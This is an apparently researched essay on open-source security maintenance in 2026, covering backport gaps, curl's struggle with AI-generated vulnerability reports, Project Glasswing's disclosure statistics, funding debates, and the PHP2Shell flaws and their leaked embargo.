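A fast schedule doesn't help if nobody puts the fix into the release. Many open-source projects, like PostgreSQL, keep a branch for each older version they support (*Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches*, 2022). Someone has to backport each patch to every branch that needs it.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, looked for vulnerabilities that maintainers had fixed in the main branch without ever adding the fix to the latest release. Nisimi calls these backport gaps. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), an interview published on November 2, Nisimi explains that many of the fixes mention the number of a security advisory, which makes them easy to find in a project's public history. The next step is to check whether the latest release includes them.

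Attackers can run the same search. They don't need to discover a flaw, because the maintainers have already described it and published a fix. Meanwhile, users may have installed the newest release and believe they are safe.

Nisimi says most of the maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw, so ignorance isn't the main cause. Backporting is largely manual, and only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have a label that is supposed to start backporting automatically, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails. Small teams tend to spend their time on features.

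Nisimi now scans for these gaps automatically, and the results number "in the thousands". They are best read as suspected gaps, because a release may lack a fix if it never contained the flawed code or if the maintainers corrected it in another way. Orca also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. Nisimi says the search turned up serious vulnerabilities in popular projects, and if only one result in ten is real, hundreds of published fixes aren't yet in a release that users can install.

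These gaps affect the current release, unlike the flaws in old versions that Chainguard described. They also last longer than Chrome's patch gap, which ends when the next version comes out. More frequent releases would close a backport gap if the project builds each one from its newest code, but not if it keeps using a branch that never received the fix.

A count of patches can therefore overstate how much a project has repaired. A fix in the main branch looks finished to its developer and to anyone counting commits, even if it has not been copied to older versions. AI should be good at finding these missing fixes, since comparing two branches is much easier than finding a new flaw. A maintainer still has to check that the copied fix works in the older code, and projects such as PHP that support several versions at once have to repeat the check for each version.

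### Faulty updates and the load on users

A supplier can release fixes more often without causing more faults. Suppose it produces 120 fixes a month, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something at a particular company. The company can expect a fault about every eight months, whether the fixes arrive in one monthly release or in eight. Eight releases would contain only 15 fixes each, which makes it easier to find the one that caused a fault. But if less careful testing doubled the chance that each fix breaks something, the company could expect a fault about every four months.

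How much work frequent updates create depends on how people install them. Someone who restarts Chrome every ten days gets all the waiting fixes at once, so extra releases add no work. With two releases a week, a company that spends two working days testing each one would be testing on four days out of five. In practice it would skip some releases or test only a few machines, as many companies already do with Microsoft's monthly updates. Google suggests that organizations that must check every change use Extended Stable, a version of Chrome that changes less often.

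A company that restarts 400 Ubuntu servers for every kernel release would go from about 5,200 restarts a year on the four-week cycle to 10,400 on the new one. If it was already installing the two-week security releases, the number would hardly change.

Installing updates immediately is also risky because the update itself may be malicious. Attackers have broken into the accounts of open-source developers and published harmful versions of their libraries. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* finds that half of organizations use some libraries within a day of release, before anyone has had much time to notice a problem. Datadog sells security tools, but the risk is real and is a reason to qualify the advice to patch at once. Chrome depends on more than 2,300 outside components, and Google is starting to update all of them automatically to their latest versions, with plans to check for warning signs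 first. For libraries with no urgent security fix, waiting a few days is probably wise.

The case for releasing fixes quickly is strongest when they are already public. Attackers can read a Chrome or Linux fix before most users receive it, so delaying the release to fit a schedule mainly helps attackers. Microsoft has more reason to wait, because it can keep a Windows fix secret until Patch Tuesday.

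## Volunteer projects: curl, Project Glasswing and the call for funding

Google pays the developers who review Chrome's fixes, but many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers. Of these projects, curl is probably the best documented, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blogs about nearly every change in how it handles vulnerabilities. curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, and many other programs include it.

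### curl's year

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. In 2025 it received a wave of AI-generated reports of flaws that weren't real, from people who had done no research, according to It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security*. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

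Even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to the roundup *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

Ending the bounty reduced curl's workload only briefly, if at all. People kept sending reports with no prospect of a reward, and on June 15 Stenberg wrote in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project had been under "huge pressure" for about four months, since roughly mid-February.

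Curl's maintainers refused to take vulnerability reports throughout July. They also postponed version 8.22.0 by two weeks, to September 2, to leave time for the reports that had piled up by August. Customers with paid support contracts still got help, but anyone else with an emergency had to wait.

The pause went well for the maintainers, who returned to reviewing new features and tidying neglected code. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. curl issues its own CVE numbers, and the rules for issuers require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case came up.

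A July without a high-severity vulnerability in curl was likely anyway. The project published only two from 2021 until October 2026, or about one every three years, so the chance of one coming up in any given month was around 3%. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a project can safely stop accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg said in August that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from the pause.

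The maintainers learned of the next high-severity flaw in the autumn. To fix it, they moved the release of version 8.23.0 up by a few weeks, to October 14, and included fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities, as Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). If someone had reported the same flaw on July 1, nobody would have read the report until August 3.

Ten days after that release, curl had another 13 confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with and was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24, 2026. A year earlier, in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg had put the rate at three or four a week. The new rate is about twenty times as high, though it describes one bad week rather than the whole autumn.

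In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt strained and overloaded. He also announced that, from October 26, the project would handle reports of low and medium severity in public and keep only high and critical ones private.

### Why valid reports can be the heavier load

Most reports curl received in 2025 described no real security problem, and its seven-person security team closed them quickly. A report that seems valid takes much longer. The team tests the finder's code, works out what triggers the bug and what an attacker could do with it, agrees on a severity, and writes a first patch. Someone also has to identify which release introduced the flaw, write an advisory, and arrange when to publish it.

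A false report needs only the first of these steps, while a valid one needs them all. That is why the hypothetical team described earlier had more than twice as much work when most of its reports were valid.

A minor vulnerability still needs most of this work. Stenberg says that over the last few years the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity. So curl's maintainers probably spend most of their security time on flaws unlikely to do serious harm.

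False reports also take up maintainers' time, because a language model can describe a nonexistent flaw so convincingly that a maintainer may have to study the code to rule it out. In May, curl received five findings from Claude Mythos Preview, all labeled as confirmed. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The German site KIberblick, in *Glasswing* (2026), adds that the checking took hours and that the vulnerability was of low severity. When people advise Stenberg to ignore the "AI slop", he replies that this isn't an option, since nobody can tell which reports are slop without reading them.

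### Project Glasswing's figures

Anthropic has sent reports to hundreds of other projects through Project Glasswing, and it publishes running totals of the reports' outcomes. By May 22, the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate flaws. Mythos Preview estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. The count falls at almost every later step.

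| Step | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | Not given | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The May review figures cover only findings that the model had rated high or critical, and 1,094 of the 1,752 kept that rating. The number reported can exceed the number confirmed because Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers without review, often at the maintainers' request. These made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports by November.

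By November, 87% of the candidates had not gone to a maintainer, mainly because people have to check them first and there are too few people to do it. Anthropic says it also has many confirmed bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report. The 629 patches equal less than 2% of the 37,966 candidates, but that figure reflects Anthropic's backlog more than the maintainers'. The maintainers' backlog is the 4,458 reported findings with no known patch.

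The 6% figure from May is also easy to misread because, as Anthropic pointed out, it was measured early in the usual 90-day embargo. A project that fixes every flaw exactly 60 days after hearing of it would have a repair rate of zero on day 45. Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches, because projects don't always announce them. But it accepted that part of the shortfall was real, since its reports were going to maintainers who were already overworked.

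Maintainers seem to have dealt with the serious reports first. By Anthropic's estimate, 530 of the flaws reported by May were of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%), compared with 22 of the other 1,066 (2%).

The 12% in November isn't a final repair rate either, because more than two thirds of the reports went out after May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for the first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those after more than five months, or somewhat more if Anthropic has since struck out some of them as duplicates. Between May and November, Anthropic's net total of reports grew by an average of about 21 a day, while the number of patches grew by about three a day.

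### The argument over the count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thinks the results look like a "staggering failure". In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 fixes, not 629, and only 15 new ones since early September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but the numbers are accurate and come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings that marks 217 as fixed.

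The ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard. Garrity noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patched findings. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 in roughly the two months when the ledger added 15. That is about three a day, so repair has continued at its summer pace even as more reports have gone out.

Garrity also cites the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic counts a finding as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, so the number mainly shows that Claude often finds the same bug twice. Many of these duplicates had already gone to maintainers, who presumably had to sort them out. Garrity gives better evidence for his worry in his September post, where he found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

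The two sides also disagree about how many of the findings are real. The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of all candidates. The confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer doesn't plan to fix.

curl's experience was much worse. On October 8, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets projects request a scan and check the findings themselves. By then, the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. A curl maintainer signed the project up. On November 5, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single delivery, along with 23 ordinary bugs, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Anthropic's analysis rated 44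 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium.

VulnCheck reported on November 9 that curl had judged 25 of these claims, confirming six (24%) as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejecting 19.

Part of the gap between 94% and 24% probably arises because no outside firm had filtered the curl findings. The standards also differ, since the firms check whether a bug is real, while curl's maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability. A crash that happens only when a programmer misuses the library could count as a real bug but not as a vulnerability. The 24% comes from 25 verdicts on one project, whose code many people had already searched for flaws, so the rate may well be higher in other projects.

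Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. In September, among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. A maintainer who trusts Claude's rating will sometimes drop other work for a flaw that could have waited.

In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain. The ledger partly answers this objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of fingerprint calculated from the details. When the details come out, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the company hasn't changed them, though this can't show that the finding matters.

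### Money and staff

After the PHP emergency in October, Quintin argued in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's post that critical software depends on a few people working in their free time and that corporations should contribute money and people.

Some companies were already giving money. In March, the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its models and donated $4 million in cash, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*.

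Those amounts are small relative to the problem. If the $12.5 million were shared equally among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, each would get about $18,000. At a cost of $150,000 a year for an engineer, a figure assumed for illustration, that would pay for about six weeks of work.

The balance between credits and cash also matters. Anthropic offered up to $25 in credits for every dollar in cash. Credits can pay for finding more flaws, sorting reports and drafting patches, but they can't pay a volunteer to take time off from another job to review the results.

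Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, supported the March grants but said money alone wouldn't solve the problem and that maintainers also needed people to help process reports. He told IT Brew, in *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026), that the core Linux team could handle its own workload but some other popular projects might need help with triage and with assigning CVEs.

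Outside staff can reproduce crashes and check for duplicates within days of joining, but deciding whether a change is safe takes someone who knows the code. In 2025, curl's security team consisted entirely of longtime maintainers. A company that lends an engineer for a month may use up more of the maintainers' time than it saves, while a two-year loan would probably be worthwhile.

*The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), a guest post for the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), offers some evidence from PHP that paying for repair works. Follow-up work from a 2024 audit, funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, turned up early signs of the problem behind one of October's two critical flaws. Funded engineers later did much of the intensive repair work. The example also shows the limits of an audit, since the fix did not come out until 2026. The PHP Foundation blamed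 weak decision-making as well as a lack of resources.

Firefox is another encouraging case. Its code is open source, but Mozilla has paid staff, who found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla also had early access to the model and controls its own releases, so salaries may explain only part of the difference between Firefox and volunteer projects.

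The evidence from grants is weaker. The Linux Foundation says that Alpha-Omega, its security fund, has a record of "turning money into security" and has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. Those figures don't measure how much safer the software became. A better test would compare how quickly funded and unfunded projects patch the flaws that Anthropic reports to them, ideally among projects of similar size.

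Companies that depend on curl had a good reason to pay for it during its July pause, because paying customers could still get help with vulnerabilities. None signed up, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried.

Companies may also have expected someone else to pay. Suppose 1,000 companies would each gain $1,000 a year from a curl security engineer who costs $150,000. Together they would gain $1 million, but none of them has a reason to hire the engineer alone, and each gets the fixes for free if another company pays. Joint funds and government money can remove this problem by spreading the cost, but appeals to corporate generosity don't.

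The OpenSSF post asks governments to fund audits and also the expertise, testing, decision-making and maintenance that repairs require. It also says that vendors and operators must get the fixes into running systems.

Companies have also formed coalitions to do some of the repair work. The Linux Foundation launched one called Akrites, which promises to send fixes to each project on the maintainers' terms. Where a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort". This could help a great deal with abandoned software, where nobody currently receives reports. In active projects, fixes still have to wait for the maintainers to review them.

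Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, runs a similar project called Lightwell. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the project had fixed 400 vulnerabilities by October 6. For comparison, that is about 9% of the number of Anthropic's reports without a known patch in November.

### Fixing minor flaws in public

Another approach is to reduce the work each flaw takes. When a report is handled privately, only a few trusted people see it. They can't ask for outside help, and they often receive duplicate reports from finders who don't know about one another.

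Since October 26, curl has put most reports in its public issue tracker on GitHub. A maintainer labels each one as needing assessment, and anyone can comment. The maintainers then label it as a bug or as a vulnerability with a severity, and will reconsider if someone objects convincingly. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg asks outsiders to help in this way, partly to keep the project honest.

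Working in public also gives attackers a list of unfixed flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If so, a public report is riskier than it used to be, especially if the maintainers underestimate the flaw's severity. But secrecy also gives less protection now that many people can find the same flaw with the same model.

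The OpenJS Foundation, which supports Node.js, plans to test where the balance lies. Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, often on servers. The Sovereign Tech Agency is funding the trial with €115,000, as the foundation announced on October 22 in *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS*. It has three stages:

1. Researchers write rules for deciding which kinds of vulnerability might be safe to fix in public.
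2. They test an AI-assisted classifier without changing how anyone handles the flaws. It spots duplicates and recommends public or private handling, and maintainers make the final decision.
3. They fix some eligible flaws in public and compare them with flaws that go through the private process. If the safeguards are triggered, a type of flaw can go back to private handling.

The main measure is the time from a report to a released fix in every active version. The researchers will also track duplicate reports, maintainers' effort and accidental early disclosures. There are no results yet.

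The comparison will be fair only if both groups contain similar flaws. If the private group contains the more dangerous flaws and those that are harder to fix, public fixes will look faster even if openness makes no difference. Assigning eligible flaws to the two groups at random would prevent this.

In the trial, safety will also be harder to measure than speed, because attacks on minor flaws are rare. If Node.js fixed 50 flaws in public and attackers exploited none of them early, the risk could still be as high as about 6% per flaw. Pooling results with curl and other projects would give a more reliable estimate.

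### Reports that come with a patch

Finders could also do more of the work. A reader's comment on Schneier's June post quoted a blogger who asked why Anthropic didn't attach a generated patch to each disclosure. The question is fair, because Anthropic's models can write patches, and a finder with a large computing budget can more easily pay to draft them than a volunteer can.

Anthropic now does this in part. The OSS Scanner findings sent to curl came with code to reproduce each problem and, in many cases, a suggested patch. But most of the findings that curl has judged turned out not to be vulnerabilities, and a patch is no use for those. The reproduction code is probably more valuable, because it helps the maintainers decide whether a finding is a vulnerability.

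A patch that comes with a valid report saves the maintainer some writing time, but less thinking than it seems to. Stenberg says that working out a first patch helps the curl team make sure it understands the problem. A maintainer who receives a finished patch has to gain that understanding another way or merge the change without it. The finder's tests help, but they may check only the case the finder thought of.

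Maintainers can also receive too many patches. In October, Stenberg described a steep rise in AI-assisted code changes sent to curl. Their quality was uneven, and many came with long AI-generated explanations. He suspected that some contributors didn't understand what they submitted. In response, the project limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

A limit like that makes finders choose what to send. KIberblick also runs a small AI-assisted search for vulnerabilities, and checks each finding and documents the proof before reporting it. It says it has reported 120 findings to 15 projects and that 80% are now fixed, compared with 12% for Anthropic. This is a small site describing its own work, and its projects may have been easier to deal with. But the figure fits the high repair rates that Lbath and colleagues found for carefully selected reports.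 Ten well-tested patches may get more flaws fixed than a hundred quick ones, and will take up less of the maintainers' time.

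## The PHP flaws: details leaked before the fixes were out

curl can discuss minor flaws in public because attackers gain little from them. In October 2026, PHP's maintainers had to deal with two flaws that were far too dangerous for that. PHP is an open-source programming language that runs on web servers, and WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and Magento all depend on it. Either flaw could let a stranger without a password run programs on someone else's server. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, a site was at risk even if its own code was secure, as The Hacker News points out.

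The two flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, are together known as PHP2Shell, and both have a CVSS score of 9.2. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that employs some of PHP's developers, describes their effects in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). With CVE-2026-109618, researchers could run code on servers with default settings that ran PHP inside Apache, a common web server program. With CVE-2026-109619, they did the same to one real application.

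The maintainers and their partners kept the flaws secret for ten weeks and planned to release the fixes on October 22. Details leaked on October 20, so the project moved the release up a day to October 21. In the meantime, many site owners shut down their sites.

### From the first signs to the fixes

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of the problem behind CVE-2026-109618 |
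| July 30, 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| August 11 | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI reports the same underlying problem |
| August 24 | The security company Wiz reports more ways to attack |
| September 18 | OpenAI reports more ways to attack |
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| October 20, about 15:00 UTC | The two CVE numbers begin circulating online |
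| October 21, 03:02 UTC | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, begins filtering out attacks |
| October 21, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed copies of PHP |
| October 21, by 13:44 UTC | PHP releases the fixes |
| October 23 | Another serious PHP flaw becomes public |
| November 19 | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

Accounts differ on what PHP's developers did in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that officials took no action. The PHP Foundation says the security team developed several competing fixes. Each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes to many outside extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. Users got no fix either way, but the cause was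 indecision and a shortage of experts rather than neglect. Nobody had yet found a practical way to exploit the bug, which made the fix easier to put off.

The problem behind CVE-2026-109618 was already known, but AI showed that attackers could use it. According to Wiz, building the attack took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Once Calif had a working attack, the fix became the security team's top priority, and PHP released it 71 days later. The AI research sped up a repair that had been delayed for more than a year and a half.

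OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif found one of the two flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol as part of OpenAI's program for open-source security, and that Wiz found both independently. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's newsletter is therefore only partly right to credit OpenAI's security programs with finding both. PHP's developers had scanned the code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the Foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the full danger.

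The leak began on Hacker News, a discussion forum unrelated to the news site The Hacker News. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) reports that a user there cited a "reliable source" for an announcement about two PHP flaws on October 22. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user later claimed not to have known about the embargo. The security company watchTowr then confirmed the flaws were real.

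Calif made matters worse by accidentally publishing a video of its attack. Copies circulated after the company deleted it, and the Foundation says they sped up other people's attempts to build an attack. PHP's maintainers couldn't release the fixes immediately because distributors were still preparing packages. That evening, the maintainers told all users to get ready for an urgent update.

Reports differ by ten minutes on when the fixes came out. *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026) gives 13:30 UTC, while a joint statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency puts it at 13:40, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The fixes were out by 13:44, when WordPress posted *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026), urging site owners to update.

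### Attempts and successful attacks

*Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws on October 21. The Foundation says that when the fixes came out, its security team knew of no circulating attack that worked.

People tried to exploit the flaws before the fixes came out, but there were no confirmed successes. watchTowr and the Foundation seem to mean different things by "exploitation". In *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026), Jake Knott of watchTowr says the company was seeing exploitation, with tools that people had built with AI, but that "nobody has been successful to date". Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, described the activity as people probing and trying to exploit the flaws.

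Some attacks may still have succeeded without anyone noticing. Intruders often keep control of a hacked website by installing a web shell, a hidden page that lets them send commands to the server. Wiz expected attackers to install web shells in large numbers. Updating PHP doesn't remove a web shell that is already there.

The attempt that Amazon recorded is harder to explain. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) dates it to four days before the patches and three days before the public leak. Someone may have found a flaw independently or heard about it from an insider. The attempt could also have been a test by one of the organizations told about the flaws in advance. The first two possibilities would mean that the embargo had failed before anyone posted about the flaws.

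### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard, one of nearly 100 vendors working under the embargo, published its fixed copies of PHP about six hours before the official release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, explained why in a LinkedIn post, which Barnes (2026) describes in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*.

On Friday, October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the same flaw itself, using its own tools and an AI model given a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details the next day and helped test the fixes. Lorenc says that by Tuesday night several other vendors had confirmed attacks. He decided to release the fixed copies because the flaw was easy to find, much was already public, and attacks seemed to be under way. He says disclosure guidelines allow an early release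 when there is evidence of attacks.

Adermann replied that there were no confirmed attacks, only attempts. The Foundation mainly objects that attackers could study Chainguard's fix while everyone else was still waiting for one. Barnes agrees and argues that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

They also disagree about whether Lorenc warned anyone. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately, but Adermann says Lorenc acted without communicating with the PHP team. Both could be true if Lorenc told the other vendors but not PHP's maintainers.

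Lorenc's experience is good evidence that the secret was poorly kept, but attackers could still learn much less from a rumor than from a fix. They knew from the rumor only to search PHP, which is a large program, until the fix revealed which lines to look at. Anyone could download Chainguard's copies, but few organizations could have switched to them overnight. The early release therefore probably raised the risk for more people than it protected. The harm may have been small, since the Foundation still knew of no working attack six hours later.

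### How many servers were exposed

PHP runs roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, according to OpenSSF. News reports often said, less carefully, that it runs about 70% of all websites. The percentage is also a poor guide to how many computers needed the fix, because one server can host thousands of small sites.

VirusTotal, a Google service for analyzing malicious files, counted internet addresses that it had identified as running PHP. Greig gives the results:

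| Internet addresses | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as running PHP | 5.1 million | 100% |
| Known to run a version that PHP no longer supports | At least 758,000 | 15% |
| Running the latest version before the emergency fixes | 85,000 | 1.7% |

These figures show where PHP is visible on the internet, not how many systems were vulnerable. They leave out servers that companies use only internally. They also provide little information about the other 83% of addresses, which may have run a supported but outdated version or hidden their version.

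PHP released fixes only for versions 8.2 and later, although the flaws affect versions back to 5.4. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the security company Detectify, says roughly half of PHP websites run versions older than 8.2. Cisco Talos estimates that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Half of the 5.1 million addresses would be about 2.5 million, more than three times the number that VirusTotal could confirm were running unsupported versions. The difference could be due to the many servers that don't reveal their version.

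Some of those older systems can still get a fix from their Linux distributor. Distributors often backport security fixes to older versions of PHP, and Ubuntu released updated packages on October 21. But a backported fix usually leaves the old version number in place, so a scan that checks only the number will report a patched server as vulnerable. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it was installed.

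PHP is also built into products whose owners may not know it is there. Jardim mentions hosting control panels, devices, and old marketing sites that companies have forgotten. For an organization that knows where all its PHP is, Jardim says, the job is "an afternoon of updates". Other organizations have to find it first, and the owner of a device usually has to wait for the manufacturer to supply the fix. A server that nobody maintains will stay vulnerable until it breaks or someone turns it off.

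Wiz compares PHP2Shell to Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java component, because it expects organizations to struggle with patching for some time. The October counts can't be used to test that prediction because they show servers as they were before the fixes came out. VirusTotal could repeat its count, but backported fixes would make the result hard to interpret. Counting compromised servers would be even harder because owners would have to look for hidden web shells.

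### What PHP had to fix in November

Owners who updated on October 21 were still not fully protected. Another flaw, CVE-2026-115560, became public on October 23 (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). It could also let an attacker run code on a server. PHP fixed it on November 19, 27 days later.

The November updates fixed seven critical flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one existed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete. This happened even though the maintainers had outside experts and more than two months to check their work.

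PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists the new security releases, including 8.5.13. The October release was 8.5.12, so there was no official version in between that could have fixed either flaw. A count of servers with the October fixes installed would therefore have overstated how many were safe.

Between July 1 and mid-October, the maintainers published 15 CVEs and dismissed over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or couldn't be reproduced. If each CVE came from one report, at least 87% of the reports were dismissed. That is much worse than the rate for the reviewed findings from Project Glasswing, and closer to curl's experience in 2025. PHP did have more paid help than most projects. The Foundation set up a new security team in May and hired two more people in July and September.

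### Why embargoes are weakening

An embargo works if outsiders don't find the flaw and insiders don't talk. PHP's maintainers had trouble with both.

OpenAI reported the problem behind CVE-2026-109618 on the same day as Calif, and Wiz reported it 13 days later. Chainguard found it in one night. If people rediscovered secret flaws at the old estimated rate of 5.7% a year, the chance of anyone rediscovering a particular flaw within 71 days would be about 1%. PHP2Shell is more evidence that this rate is too low, but it doesn't give a reliable new one, because several companies were searching PHP at the time, Calif and OpenAI were working in the same program, and Chainguard had a hint.

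Chainguard's search also supports Anil Madhavapeddy's warning about AI agents and public clues, since the clue was little more than the program's name. Chainguard has skilled staff and its own tools, so an ordinary criminal might have needed longer. Even so, a warning with no technical details can now be risky. PHP's public notice on October 20 confirmed which program to search, but the leak had already revealed it.

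A wide embargo is also hard to keep, because every organization that learns the secret might let it out. A rough calculation shows how much the length of an embargo and the order of notification matter. Suppose that each organization has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the secret on any given day. If n organizations keep it for d days each, and act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

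1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(n × d).

Suppose also that outsiders have a 1 in 200 chance each day of finding the flaw themselves. All of these numbers are invented.

| Embargo | Chance of a leak | Chance that outsiders find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 organizations know for 71 days | 51% | 30% |
| 10 know for 71 days, and 90 more for the last 5 | 11% | 30% |
| 10 know for 30 days, and 90 more for the last 5 | 7% | 14% |

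Telling most organizations about a flaw late makes a leak much less likely, but only a shorter embargo reduces the risk that outsiders will find the flaw themselves.

PHP's embargo was already shorter than the usual 90 days. Cutting it to 30 days would have been difficult, because the maintainers made the fix their top priority for 71 days and it still had a gap. Unless projects can repair such flaws faster, shorter embargoes would force them to release less reliable fixes or publish flaws with only a temporary workaround. Embargoes are also becoming harder to keep, and maintainers have more flaws to fix under them.

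### Who learns about a flaw first

OpenAI has proposed a procedure for flaws that affect many products at once, based on its work with PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix.
2. Some organizations get early notice so that they can adapt the fix to older versions or prepare filters against attacks.
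3. Governments join the response. For PHP, these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force and CISA.
4. Once the fix and the dates are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and other operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps people install the fix.

Early access would depend on an organization's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers would make the final decision. The group would reconsider the release date if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, or work on the fix stalled.

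The second stage let Cloudflare begin filtering attacks more than ten hours before PHP released its fixes, which helped customers who couldn't update yet. Filters can miss attacks, though, and the PHP team says only updating fully protects a server.

The drawback is that smaller organizations learn late. A large network company will do well on these criteria because it protects millions of sites and has staff to handle secrets, but a small hosting company may hear about the flaw at the same time as attackers. Ordinary PHP users had less than a day's warning in October, and even Chainguard got the full details only five days before the planned release. Volunteers also deliver fixes, including Ondřej Surý, who prepared installable packages after PHP moved the release forward. If maintainers leave such volunteers out until the last stage to protect the secret, the fix may reach users later.

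OpenAI has asked for advice on how long embargoes should last and how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. It also asks whether governments and operators should use a vulnerability to patch systems after losing administrative access to them. The question covers only systems they own or may legally manage, so this kind of patching wouldn't help with most abandoned websites. OpenAI's longer-term idea, a permanent scan of the internet that warns owners or patches their systems, could reach more abandoned sites. But a patch can break a site, and an abandoned site has nobody to repair it or give permission for the patch.

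### How much harm followed

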